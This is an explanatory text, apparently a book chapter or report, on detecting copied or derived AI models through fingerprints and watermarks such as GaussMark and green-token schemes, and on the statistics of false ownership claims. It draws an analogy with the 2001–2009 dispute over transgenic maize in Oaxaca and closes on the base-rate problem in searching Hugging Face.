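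Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that quantization, pruning, fine-tuning or a new system prompt often reduces the detection rate of secret answers to zero. Studies may disagree partly because they use different numbers of fingerprints. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses eight prompts, and a single change to the model can disable them all, whereas an owner with 1,000 can lose most of them and still have a convincing match.

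System prompts, one of the conditions in the LeaFBench benchmark, were easier to deal with. In Nasery and colleagues' tests, adding a system prompt cut the share of secret answers from 99% to 55%. Planting the fingerprints with a variety of system prompts brought it back to 98.5%.

### GaussMark: a secret vector in the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model without training it. The owner takes one feed-forward weight matrix, with d entries θ, and draws a secret list ξ of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The released model contains θ + ξ in place of θ.

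To test a text y written in reply to a prompt x, the owner uses the unmarked model to calculate the text's log-likelihood, log p(y | x). The owner then calculates its gradient g, a list of d numbers that gives the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as each weight in the matrix increases. The test statistic measures how well the secret vector lines up with this gradient:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

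where ξ · g is the sum of the products ξᵢgᵢ, and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The null hypothesis is that the text is independent of ξ. In that case we can treat g as a fixed list, and ξ · g is a weighted sum of independent normal variables. It has mean 0 and variance σ²‖g‖², so dividing by σ‖g‖ gives exactly a standard normal distribution. The p-value is 1 − Φ(ψ), where Φ(ψ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most ψ. This holds whether a person or another model wrote the text.

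For example, let σ = 1, ξ = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and g = (3, 0, 4). Then ξ · g = 6.8 and ‖g‖ = 5, so ψ = 1.36 and the p-value is 0.087. The calculation and the distribution under the null hypothesis are the same with millions of weights.

The test can detect marked text because, for a small ξ,

log p(y | x) under the marked model − log p(y | x) under the unmarked model ≈ ξ · g.

Adding ξ therefore makes the marked model more likely to produce texts with a positive ξ · g. The signal is stronger in longer texts, and Block and colleagues found that it remains fairly stable when the investigator doesn't know the exact prompt. The mark did little harm to quality. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61% of a set of school mathematics problems with it and 63% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

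An investigator can collect many texts from a suspect model, but their p-values aren't independent because the owner draws ξ only once. If ordinary English texts have somewhat similar gradients, an unlucky draw could give many unrelated texts high scores at once. The remedy is to treat all the suspect's replies as one text and calculate a single gradient. The resulting ψ again has exactly a standard normal distribution if the suspect is independent.

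### How well watermarks survive

Many other watermarks use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division depending on the preceding text. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. In an open-weight model, users control that software and could leave this step out, so the developer instead trains the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of n tokens contains a share ĝ, the test is roughly

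z = (ĝ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n).

With γ = 0.25 and 27% green tokens, z is only 1.5 for 1,000 tokens but 4.6 for 10,000.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested both designs on Llama 2 7B. After each change to the model, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens each and counted how many the watermark test detected at a 5% false positive rate.

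| Change to the marked model | GaussMark | Green-token watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 96–99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 91–97% | 98–100% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |

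Quantization does little damage to the mark, because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging and fine-tuning do much more damage. The merge test is harsher than most real merges of a marked release, because both parents in a real merge would usually descend from the marked model.

Two 2026 papers confirm this pattern at a stricter 1% false positive rate. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) found that GaussMark's detection rate on Llama 2 7B was 85% after 4-bit quantization. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 78% for news-style text but only 30% for answers to instructions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an equal-weight merge cut GaussMark's detection rate on Llama 3.1 8B from about 89% to 34%.

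Scharff and colleagues also improved the green-token watermark's resistance to merging. At every training step they temporarily average the marked model with the original, in random proportions, and adjust the weights so that the average also produces watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average without lowering the quality of the unmerged model. They have not yet adapted the technique to GaussMark.

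OpenStamp changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. After the same fine-tuning on Alpaca, it detected 100% of news-style texts and 70% of answers. But its score compares the text's likelihood under the marked and unmarked models, and the normal value of that score depends on who wrote the text. This means there is no single null distribution, so OpenStamp can't provide a general p-value as GaussMark does. A method with a known false positive rate may be more useful for an accusation of copying, even if its detection rate is lower.

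### From marked texts to marked models

These detection rates are for single short texts, but an investigator can usually get far more text from a suspect model, so a watermark too weak to detect in one text may still identify the model. For example, the test detected the green-token watermark in only 22% of texts after the model was fine-tuned on web text. If the z-scores of individual texts are roughly normal, that rate implies an average z of about 0.87. Pooling 100 such texts would raise it to about 8.7, which is overwhelming evidence. The true gain would be smaller, because texts repeat common phrases and the investigator should count each repeated sequence only once.

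Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues developed a semantically conditioned watermark, which they add by training the model to favour green tokens only in one domain, such as French, while leaving its other output unchanged. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it up to 1,000 questions in French, joins the replies and calculates one z-score. They report detecting the watermark every time after fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, while the watermarked Llama 3.1 8B lost only about one percentage point on benchmarks.

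*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, another method that ties the mark to a domain. It detected the mark in all 57 tests (19 conditions on each of three models). The only controls were the three unmarked base models. None produced a false positive, but with only three controls, the true false positive rate could be as high as 63%.

*The Shape of Ownership* also found that a model trained on a marked model's outputs can inherit the mark, even if the training data include none of the owner's private test questions. Green-token watermarks, which developers plant by a form of distillation, can spread the same way. A match with such a mark may therefore mean someone trained a model on the marked model's outputs without copying any weights. Secret answers to a few thousand specific prompts are less likely to spread this way, since ordinary outputs would rarely contain them.

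Determined opponents have defeated planted marks of both kinds, so the absence of a mark doesn't show that a model is independent.

### False claims of ownership

The probabilities above assume that the owner chose the secret without knowing anything about the suspect. A dishonest accuser can violate this assumption by sending 100 prompts to someone else's model, writing down the replies and presenting them as fingerprints planted long ago. All 100 will match, and with w = 3 the formula gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is meaningless because nobody made a random choice.

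GaussMark has the same weakness. Anyone who already has a text can calculate its gradient and choose a "secret" ξ that points in the same direction. The statistic ψ then equals ‖ξ‖/σ, which is about √d for a vector of the usual length, or about 7,000 for a matrix with 50 million entries.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, point out that most earlier research focused on dishonest suspects and gave little attention to dishonest accusers. Their standard remedy for forged marks is a dated commitment. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest, or to recover a well-chosen secret from its digest. The procedure could be adapted to a language model as follows.

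1. Before release, the owner puts the secret prompts and answers, or the vector ξ, in a file with the owner's name, a copy of the marked model and a long random string.
2. The owner publishes the file's digest somewhere that gives it a reliable date.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the file to a neutral verifier, who recalculates the digest and checks the date.
4. The verifier confirms that the owner's model carries the mark, then tests the suspect without letting the accuser handle the results.
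5. The verifier applies a threshold set before the claim arrived.

An accuser can no longer invent the secret after seeing the suspect, because its digest would have to predate the suspect.

### What a dated commitment doesn't solve

Liu and colleagues then showed that an accuser can commit to evidence before a competitor's model is released and still make a false claim. They worked with image classifiers, which often make the same mistakes on the same slightly altered pictures even when different companies trained them. An accuser can prepare pictures that are likely to fool many models, commit to the wrong labels and wait for a competitor to release a model that gives those labels. Such claims succeeded under every scheme tested, including claims on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports that a fingerprint registered early can match independent models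 registered later.

The equivalent for language models would be a set of prompts to which most models happen to give the same odd-looking answers. A commitment proves when the accuser chose the prompts, but not that the choice was random. The verifier should therefore also try them on independent models, preferably ones trained on data similar to the suspect's. If those models also give the "secret" answers, the match isn't evidence of descent.

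Another safeguard is to prevent the owner from choosing the answers. Chain & Hash derives them from the prompts and a secret key with a hash function, and Nasery and colleagues say that doing the same for their fingerprints would make false claims computationally infeasible. Whether it would depends on the number of prompts and the number of candidate answers for each. If each answer is one of three candidates for its prompt, an accuser who has seen ten of a suspect model's answers would need to try only about 59,000 keys to reproduce all ten, which a computer could do very quickly.

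Combining the two safeguards would be stronger. The owner could commit to the prompts and candidate answers, then use a public random number published afterwards to choose which answers to train in. The limit of 1/w per prompt would then hold even if the owner were dishonest, as long as the suspect's developer had no access to the marked model or its outputs.

The threshold is another source of disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a judge to set it. Using the highest score among several independent models makes false claims easier, because another independent model may score higher. Using the lowest score among known copies protects innocent developers but lets more altered copies escape detection. Averaging the two groups is a compromise. All three options require the judge to train or collect suitable models before hearing any case.

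Secrecy also conflicts with a fair hearing, because the accused developer will want to examine the prompts and repeat the test. An owner with a large stock of fingerprints can reveal 100 in one dispute and keep thousands secret for later ones. GaussMark has only one ξ, so revealing it exposes the whole mark.

### What a shared mark can't identify

Developers can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded, and people can keep using those copies even if the next version is marked. Marking a new copy of the old model may also be pointless. Bakshi and colleagues say OpenStamp doesn't suit models whose original weights are public, because the mark depends on keeping those weights private. Some developers may have planted marks without documenting them, but for most models already released, investigators have to rely on weight comparisons and behavioural tests.

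A public release also gives everyone the same marked file. If a suspect model carries the mark, the owner learns which base model it came from, but not who took the weights, whether they had permission or how many other developers modified the model in between. The match would be the same for a company that fine-tuned someone else's lawful derivative as for one that downloaded the original and ignored its licence.

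An owner who supplies the weights privately to a limited number of companies can give each one a differently marked copy. In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, the owner creates a common pool of fingerprints and includes each one in each copy with probability p. With a pool of 2,048 and p = 0.243, a copy contains about 498 fingerprints and shares about 121 of them with any other copy. If all the fingerprints survive, the owner can easily tell which copy a suspect model came from. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the scheme nearly always identified at least one culprit when three recipients combined their copies to avoid detection, provided the pool contained more than 2,048 fingerprints. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) continues the work on separate marks for each licensee.

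## Transgenic maize in Oaxaca: a dispute over detection, 2001 to 2009

Engineers modify a crop by inserting a new gene, called a transgene, along with short stretches of DNA that control it. The plant's descendants can inherit this DNA, which can then serve as a marker of their ancestry. Between 2001 and 2009, biologists argued over whether such DNA had reached traditional maize in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Their marker was more specific than most of the traits that investigators compare in AI models, but they still disagreed about contamination, sampling and what counted as a positive result.

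Maize originated in Mexico, where farmers maintain landraces (traditional local varieties) by saving seed from each harvest. The government banned planting transgenic maize in 1998 but still allowed imports of American grain, which came to 6.5 million tons in 2001. About a quarter of American maize was transgenic by 2000, according to *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005). A farmer who planted grain sold as food could introduce a transgene, and pollen could then carry it to neighbouring plants.

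### How PCR finds a transgene

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to see. A laboratory adds primers, which are short pieces of DNA that bind to either end of the target, and an enzyme that copies the DNA between them. Each cycle of heating and cooling can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰) copies. The laboratory then runs the product through a gel, where copies of the expected length form a visible band.

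Laboratories usually detect transgenic maize by testing for the 35S promoter, a piece of DNA from the cauliflower mosaic virus that switches on the gene next to it. Every commercial transgenic maize variety at the time except Monsanto's GA21 contained it. GA21 contains another common marker, the NOS terminator, which comes from a bacterium and marks the end of a gene. Testing for both markers can therefore detect all the commercial varieties.

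PCR is so sensitive that a trace of stray DNA in the laboratory can produce a positive result. Mann (2002), in *Has GM Corn 'Invaded' Mexico?*, quotes the molecular biologist Marilyn Warburton, who advised repeating any positive test and then confirming it by another method. Repetition alone can't expose contamination that was already in the sample, because every repeat will detect it again.

### Quist and Chapela's two claims

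David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, of the University of California, Berkeley, collected six ears of maize from four fields in the mountains of Oaxaca in late 2000. In *Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico* (2001), they reported the 35S promoter in four of the six ears. They also found it in grain from a store run by Diconsa, a government agency that distributes subsidised food.

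Quist and Chapela's negative controls were blue maize from Peru and seeds collected in the same mountains in 1971, before transgenic maize existed. Both tested negative. American transgenic maize, the positive control, gave strong bands, while the four ears gave weak ones. They had pooled all the kernels from each ear, so a weak band could mean that only a few kernels carried the promoter. The sequences of the copied DNA were at least 98% identical to those of promoters in commercial use.

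Their second claim was about where the promoter was in the maize genome. They used inverse PCR, in which a laboratory cuts the DNA, joins the ends of each fragment to form a circle, and uses primers that point outwards from the known sequence. The reaction should then copy the unknown DNA on either side of that sequence. They obtained eight varied sequences and concluded that the promoter had entered the genome in many places, sometimes after the inserted DNA had broken up and recombined.

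This was the more alarming claim, because a gene's effects depend partly on its position in the genome. It also surprised people who worked with transgenic maize. Peggy Lemaux, another Berkeley biologist, told Mann that she had never seen such instability in ten years.

### What fell and what stood

Kaplinsky, Braun, Lisch and colleagues (2002), in *Maize transgene results in Mexico are artefacts*, argued that the claim about the transgenes' position rested on a fault in the inverse PCR. Wager, LaFayette and Parrott (2002), in *Letter received on Wednesday 14, August, 2002*, explained what probably went wrong. Only one end of a primer matched the commonly used 35S promoter, and the other seemed to match DNA that occurs naturally in maize, so the reaction could copy ordinary maize DNA with no transgene nearby. A correct product should have included part of the promoter and a particular cutting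 site, but these were incomplete or missing in the published sequences.

Nature, which had published the paper, said in a 2002 editorial note that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper". It didn't retract the paper, but published the criticisms alongside a response and new data from Quist and Chapela and left readers to judge.

The evidence for many insertion sites was no longer credible. The claim of a "high level of gene flow" was also unsupported, because six ears were too few to estimate a rate. The finding that transgenic DNA was present had better support, because it came from ordinary PCR with negative controls, and the new data included a test that detects DNA without copying it. But Wager and colleagues doubted this finding too, arguing that PCR shows only that transgenic DNA might be present.

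Many critics thought transgenic maize was probably growing in Mexico. That was a reasonable expectation given the imports, but it didn't make the results from these ears any more reliable.

Government agencies had meanwhile collected their own samples. Mann reported a preliminary finding that 12% of plants had transgenic promoters, and one of the scientists involved stressed that it was based only on PCR. But The Scientist's *Mexican study confirms GM contamination of maize* quotes Jorge Soberón, who ran the national biodiversity commission, as saying, "It is confirmed. There is no doubt about it." Soberón later co-authored the survey that found no transgenes.

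### A search that found nothing

In 2003 and 2004, Ortiz-García and colleagues collected 153,746 seeds from 870 plants in 125 fields in the same mountains. They sent the seeds to two commercial laboratories, Genetic ID and GeneScan, which ground them in batches and tested each batch for the 35S promoter and the NOS terminator.

When a search finds nothing, positive controls are needed to show that the test could detect transgenic material. Each run included samples with as little as 0.01% transgenic material, or one seed in 10,000, and no batch contained more than 5,630 seeds. The laboratories also tested for a natural maize gene to check that each sample contained usable DNA. They ran every test in duplicate, and all the maize samples were negative for both markers.

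The result sets an upper limit on how common transgenic seeds could have been. If a share q of all seeds carries a transgene, the chance that n independent seeds include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If transgenic seeds were more common than 3/n, the search would have had at least a 95% chance of including one.

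With 153,746 independent seeds, the limit is 0.002%. But all the seeds on an ear have the same mother, so Ortiz-García and colleagues also did the calculation with each mother plant as a single observation. With 870 plants, the limit on the share of ears with any transgenic seeds is 0.34%, about 177 times as high. (The paper gives 0.32%, which fits 929 plants, the total from its own table of localities.)

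Both limits assume that the test never misses a transgenic seed. If it missed half of them, the limits would double.

### How many independent samples are there on an ear of maize?

Cleveland, Soleri and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting (trans)gene flow to landraces in centers of crop origin*, objected that the survey had far fewer independent samples than seeds. They calculated an effective population size, Nₑ, which estimates how many unrelated individuals would represent the population's genes as well as the actual sample does. For n seeds from P mother plants,

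Nₑ = n / ((n − 1)/(4P) + 1).

As n grows, Nₑ approaches 4P, so the seeds from one ear count as at most about four independent seeds, however many an investigator takes. The 103,620 seeds collected in 2004 have an effective size of only 2,972.

Cleveland and colleagues also refused to combine the 16 localities sampled that year, because nobody knew how much the maize differed genetically between them. Each locality had an effective size between 82 and 311. The table shows how the upper limit for 2004 depends on these choices.

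| What counts as an independent sample | Number in 2004 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each seed | 103,620 | 0.003% |
| Effective size, all localities combined | 2,972 | 0.1% |
| Each mother plant | 765 | 0.4% |
| Effective size, each locality separately | 82 to 311 | 1.0% to 3.6% |

In *Reply to Cleveland et al.* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005), the survey team accepted the idea of effective size but defended combining the localities. If transgenic seeds had the same frequency everywhere, the chance of missing them in all 16 localities would be the product of the 16 separate chances, which gives the 0.1% limit.

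The reply also gave a more cautious limit of 0.8%, calculated with Fisher's method, in case the localities weren't independent. But Fisher's method also assumes independence, so the higher limit doesn't correct for dependence between localities.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The combined limit applies to a frequency shared by the whole area, while the separate limits apply to individual villages. A village could have had 1% transgenic seed even if the average across the area was below 0.1%.

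Effective size may also understate the chance of detection, because it measures how well a sample represents gene frequencies, while a search needs only one transgenic seed to succeed. Each seed gets half its genes from its father, and the seeds on one ear can have many fathers. If pollen mixes well, 100 seeds from an ear give nearly 100 separate chances to detect a transgene in the pollen, but they give far fewer if most pollen comes from a few nearby plants. Cleveland and colleagues knew of no study that had identified the fathers of individual seeds on an ear.

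Their advice to take a few seeds from each of many plants holds either way. By their formula, 9,000 seeds from 4,500 plants represent a population about as well as 600,000 seeds from 1,500 plants.

They also pointed out that the survey area contained only a small part of Oaxaca's maize. Ortiz-García and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to represent the whole state and had warned against extrapolating. A news report in Nature (2005) took the survey to suggest that measures to purge the crops of transgenes had worked, but the survey couldn't show a decline because nobody had a reliable estimate of the earlier frequency.

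### Transgenes in three of 23 localities

*Transgenes in Mexican maize* (Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2009) reported on samples that the government agencies had collected in 2001, apparently the same ones that produced the preliminary 12% figure. An outside researcher had divided the seeds from each ear between two laboratories and coded them so that neither knew where the seeds came from.

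In the first round of PCR, both laboratories found the 35S promoter in ten of the 23 localities. That round used up the plant tissue, so they grew new plantlets from the same ears and required positive results from at least two separate DNA extractions. This time they confirmed the promoter in only three localities, with 21 of 1,867 plantlets (1.1%) positive.

The stricter rule mattered because a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 19 positives among 1,867 plantlets with no transgenes. Some of the other seven localities may have been false positives, as Snow (2009) suggests in *Unwanted Transgenes Re-Discovered in Oaxacan Maize*. But the second round used different seeds, so it may have missed rare transgenic seeds from some of those localities.

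Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues then tested ten of the positive plantlets with a Southern blot. In this method, a laboratory cuts up the DNA, sorts the pieces by length, transfers them to a membrane and adds a radioactive probe that sticks to the target sequence. The method doesn't copy the target, so a trace of contamination is normally too small to see. A Southern blot can easily miss a target when there isn't enough DNA, but it gave no false positives in their tests. It confirmed eight of the ten plantlets, and one of the other two had only half the usual amount of DNA.

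More than 17,000 seeds collected in 2002 all tested negative, but none came from the three confirmed localities. In 2004 the researchers returned to two of those localities, Santa María Jaltianguis and Santiago Xiacui, and took leaves from 300 plants in each of 30 fields per village. By the 3/n rule, 300 plants are enough to detect a frequency of 1% in a field with 95% probability. The researchers found the promoter in eight fields in Jaltianguis and three in Xiacui. These 11 fields out of 60 can't be used to estimate a rate for the region, because the researchers had chosen the villages for their earlier positive results.

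### Why clustering hides transgenes

Ortiz-García and colleagues had sampled both of those villages in 2004 and found nothing. Clustering may explain the difference.

Suppose 0.1% of the seeds in an area of 100 equal fields are transgenic. If the transgenic seeds are spread evenly, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If they are all in one field, where they make up 10% of the seeds, an investigator who takes 300 seeds from each of ten random fields has only a 10% chance of picking that field. Taking 30 seeds from every field uses the same number of seeds and raises the chance of detection to 96%.

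Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues simulated how transgenes would spread if a few farmers planted transgenic seed by accident. Most fields ended up with almost none, and a few had more than 2%. The table shows the chance that each survey would have found a transgene if it made up 0.02% of all copies of the gene and pollen mixed freely within each field.

| Survey | Spread evenly | Clustered as in the simulation |
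|---|---|---|
| 2001, Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 33% | 22% |
| 2002, Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 99% | 87% |
| 2003, Ortiz-García and colleagues | Nearly 100% | 82% |
| 2004, Ortiz-García and colleagues | Nearly 100% | 94% |

Clustering lowers the chance of detection, but the amount in the simulation doesn't fully explain the negative survey. If the survey's two years were independent, it would have missed the transgenes in both only about 1% of the time (0.18 × 0.06). Either transgenes were rarer or more clustered than in the simulation, or the survey was unlucky. Stronger clustering is plausible because the simulation assumed that farmers gave up transgenic seed after one season.

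In the two villages, Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues tested leaves in batches of 50, and 14 of the 360 batches were positive, which implies that about 0.08% of the plants carried the promoter. The other survey tested about 12,000 seeds from these villages in 2004. If transgenic plants were that common and evenly spread, and pollen was well mixed, pollen alone should have produced about five transgenic seeds in that sample, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

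But those seeds came from only five fields in each village. If 8 in 30 fields in Jaltianguis and 3 in 30 in Xiacui contained transgenes, the chance that all ten fields were free of them is

(22/30)⁵ × (27/30)⁵ ≈ 0.125,

or one in eight. The two surveys are therefore compatible, even though one found transgenes in the same villages and year in which the other found none. Snow, who had co-authored the negative survey, accepted the new findings and suggested patchiness as the likely explanation.

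### The dispute over laboratory practice

Bernd Schoel, another co-author of the negative survey and a vice-president of Genetic ID, disagreed. He and the company's founder, John Fagan, argued that the positive results of Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues probably came from laboratory contamination.

Genetic ID had tested the ten positive leaf samples commercially and initially reported nine as negative, although its gels showed bands of the right length. Schoel and Fagan considered the bands too faint. A plant inherits a transgene from one parent or both, so they expected leaf tissue from a single plant to give a signal equivalent to 50% or 100% transgenic material. A much weaker signal would suggest stray DNA.

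Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues replied in *Resolution of the Mexican transgene detection controversy* (2009) that the brightness of a band after ordinary PCR is a poor measure of the starting amount of DNA. They also argued that contamination wouldn't have affected the same seed families in two separate laboratories, and put the probability of such a match below 0.001. The copied promoters also had three slightly different sequences, which a single contaminant wouldn't explain.

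The match between laboratories is good evidence against contamination inside either one, but contamination before the seeds were divided could have affected both. The Southern blots are stronger evidence because they are unlikely to detect a trace of stray DNA from any source.

Genetic ID also tested two of the ten samples with real-time PCR, which does measure quantity. One gave 100%, as a transgenic plant could, but the other gave only 0.6%. The low figure fits the critics' argument better than the reply, although the Southern blot for the same plant was positive.

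The reply also reported a test for an insecticidal protein that some transgenic maize produces. The test was positive for 33 of 347 seedlings (9.5%), compared with 1.1% in the confirmed PCR results. Only six of the 33 came from the three confirmed localities. Either the PCR had missed many transgenic plants or the protein test gave false positives, so the two methods don't support each other as well as Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues suggest.

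They had also sent Genetic ID disguised samples of known transgenic maize. The company detected one transgenic seed among 1,000 but missed two of three leaf samples. Schoel and Fagan responded that one of the missed leaves couldn't have been NK603, the commercial variety the researchers said it was. A neutral party holding the samples and the code identifying them could have settled the disagreement.

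The failures with leaves don't undermine the earlier survey much, because it tested ground seed and used a second company. But they show that the result could depend on the scoring rule. When Genetic ID learned that the leaves came from single plants, it began to report similar bands as "detected".

In *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017) set a rule in advance for handling conflicting results. They sent the same samples to three laboratories that used the same protocols. If the laboratories disagreed about a sample, each ran ten more tests and called it "likely positive" if at least five detected the target. The researchers found transgenes in one of two Oaxacan communities, but results were still inconsistent between laboratories, and even between repeated tests in the same laboratory.

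### What carries over to AI models

The more sensitive a test is, the more it needs negative controls. Stray DNA can produce a positive PCR result, and shared training data or a shared architecture can make unrelated models look alike. An independent model of similar design can serve as the control, as the Peruvian maize did. The accusation against Solar failed because it had no such control.

A second test is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. PCR can give a false positive because of contamination, while a Southern blot is more likely to miss a real transgene. With AI models, shared training data can make unrelated models look related in a behavioural test, and reordered hidden units can hide a real relationship from a simple weight comparison, but neither problem affects both tests. If both tests were behavioural, the same shared data could produce a false match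 in each.

A search that finds no descendants also sets only an upper limit on how common they are. If an investigator tests 300 independent products with a perfect test and finds none built on a particular base model, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the test detects only 36% of descendants, as the best black-box method in Shao and colleagues' benchmark did, the limit rises to about 2.8%. If the products come from 20 companies that each use one model for everything, there are only 20 independent samples, and the limit is about 14% even with a perfect test. The investigator would learn more by testing one product from each of many companies.

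Blinding helps even when a computer calculates the score, because the analyst still chooses the layers, prompts and controls. A neutral party could mix the suspect model with known descendants and independent models and remove the labels. The analyst should also set the threshold before seeing the results, because a perfect score like AWM's can depend on choosing it afterward.

The comparison with maize does not hold when investigators have the weights, because they can copy the file exactly and test it as often as they like. The Mexican laboratories used up their first plant tissue and had to continue with different seeds. Two laboratories that disagree about the same file can trace the disagreement to their methods. A model behind a commercial service is more like a field of maize, because the operator can change it before anyone repeats the test.

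Unlimited retesting doesn't remove every source of error. Repeating a calculation on the same weights gives the same answer, including any mistake, and doesn't show how often independent models score as high. Unlimited retesting also lets an accuser try different tests until one gives a match, so the test needs to be chosen in advance too.

Most models lack a marker as definite as the 35S promoter, a known DNA sequence. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so investigators usually have to judge how similar two models are. Pollen can carry a transgene into a field without the farmer's knowledge, a possibility that also arose in the Canadian patent case Monsanto v. Schmeiser, but weights reach a company's servers only if someone puts them there. That person may still not know where the weights came from if an earlier developer renamed the model.

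## Searching a repository of three million models

The disputes over Solar, Pangu, Rio and Composer 2 each concerned a single suspect model. A developer who wants to find every undisclosed descendant of a released model must instead search a very long list of candidates. An error rate that is tolerable when judging one accusation can make such a search almost useless.

### How large Hugging Face is

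Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report on the company's autumn review. In September, AI agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, which include datasets and apps as well as models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of the year, about 2,500 a day.

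According to the same source, 85.6% of these models have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Searching the 45,000 most downloaded models would therefore cover nearly all downloads, but it could miss an obscure copy that one company downloaded once and built a product on.

Even the number of acknowledged descendants is uncertain. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000. Alibaba may have included models on other sites or models that don't name Qwen as their base.

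### What model cards declare

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models, about a third of which had no model card. Bin Adil and Aamir found that most models on the site also name no parent. Some developers trained their models from scratch and had no parent to name, so a missing entry isn't evidence of concealment.

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees from the links that developers declared. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 children, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

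The trees also show how licences change. In 14.98% of the 320,065 parent-child links, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. Most changes went from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, towards permissive ones. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but Gemma descendants with a new licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that requirement.

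A changed label doesn't prove a breach, because the maker might have included the Gemma agreement among the files. But documentation is often missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive licence labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Much of the record of a model's origin may therefore disappear without anyone trying to hide it.

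These studies can cover only what developers disclose. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another licence audit, includes only the 7.1% of models with declared training data, and cautions that these may comply with licences better or worse than the rest. Family trees similarly leave out undeclared descendants, which are the models a search is meant to find.

Configuration files can fill some gaps. A model needs one to run in Hugging Face's Transformers library, because the file specifies details such as the number of layers. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the names of the settings in these files and the repository's tags. The classifiers predict missing details such as the licence and whether the maker fine-tuned, merged or quantized the parent. Their predictions raised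 the number of chains with a traceable history of modifications from 31,795 to 131,788. But a predicted licence is only a guess based on similar models, and the classifiers don't identify the parent model.

The values in a configuration file can reveal more about a model's origin than the names of the settings. The paper reproduces the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, which contains the entry "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", apparently the model its maker started from. A crawler could collect such entries with very little computation, but like the label in Cursor's network traffic, they are easy to delete.

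### What no crawl can see

A crawler can read only published files, so it can't examine a model in a private repository, on a company's own servers or behind an API. No search of Hugging Face would have found Composer 2, even though its base model was available there. A crawler would also miss files that the uploader has removed, as IplanRio did with Rio's weights, unless it had copied them earlier.

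Someone who wants to hide a model's origin has good reason not to publish its weights, so unauthorized descendants may be more common among models that a crawler can't reach. Investigators have to query those models one service at a time and rely on behavioural tests.

### Why most matches would be wrong

Suppose that 3,000 of the 3,000,000 models are undeclared descendants of one base model. Nobody knows the real number for any base model. A test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would find

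- 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 real descendants
- 0.01 × 2,997,000 = 29,970 unrelated models.

Only 2,700 of the 32,670 matches, or about 8%, would be correct. The same test would look impressive on a benchmark, but in this repository unrelated models outnumber descendants by 999 to one.

In general, if t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate, D the number of descendants and N the number of models, the share of matches that are correct is

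tD / (tD + f(N − D)).

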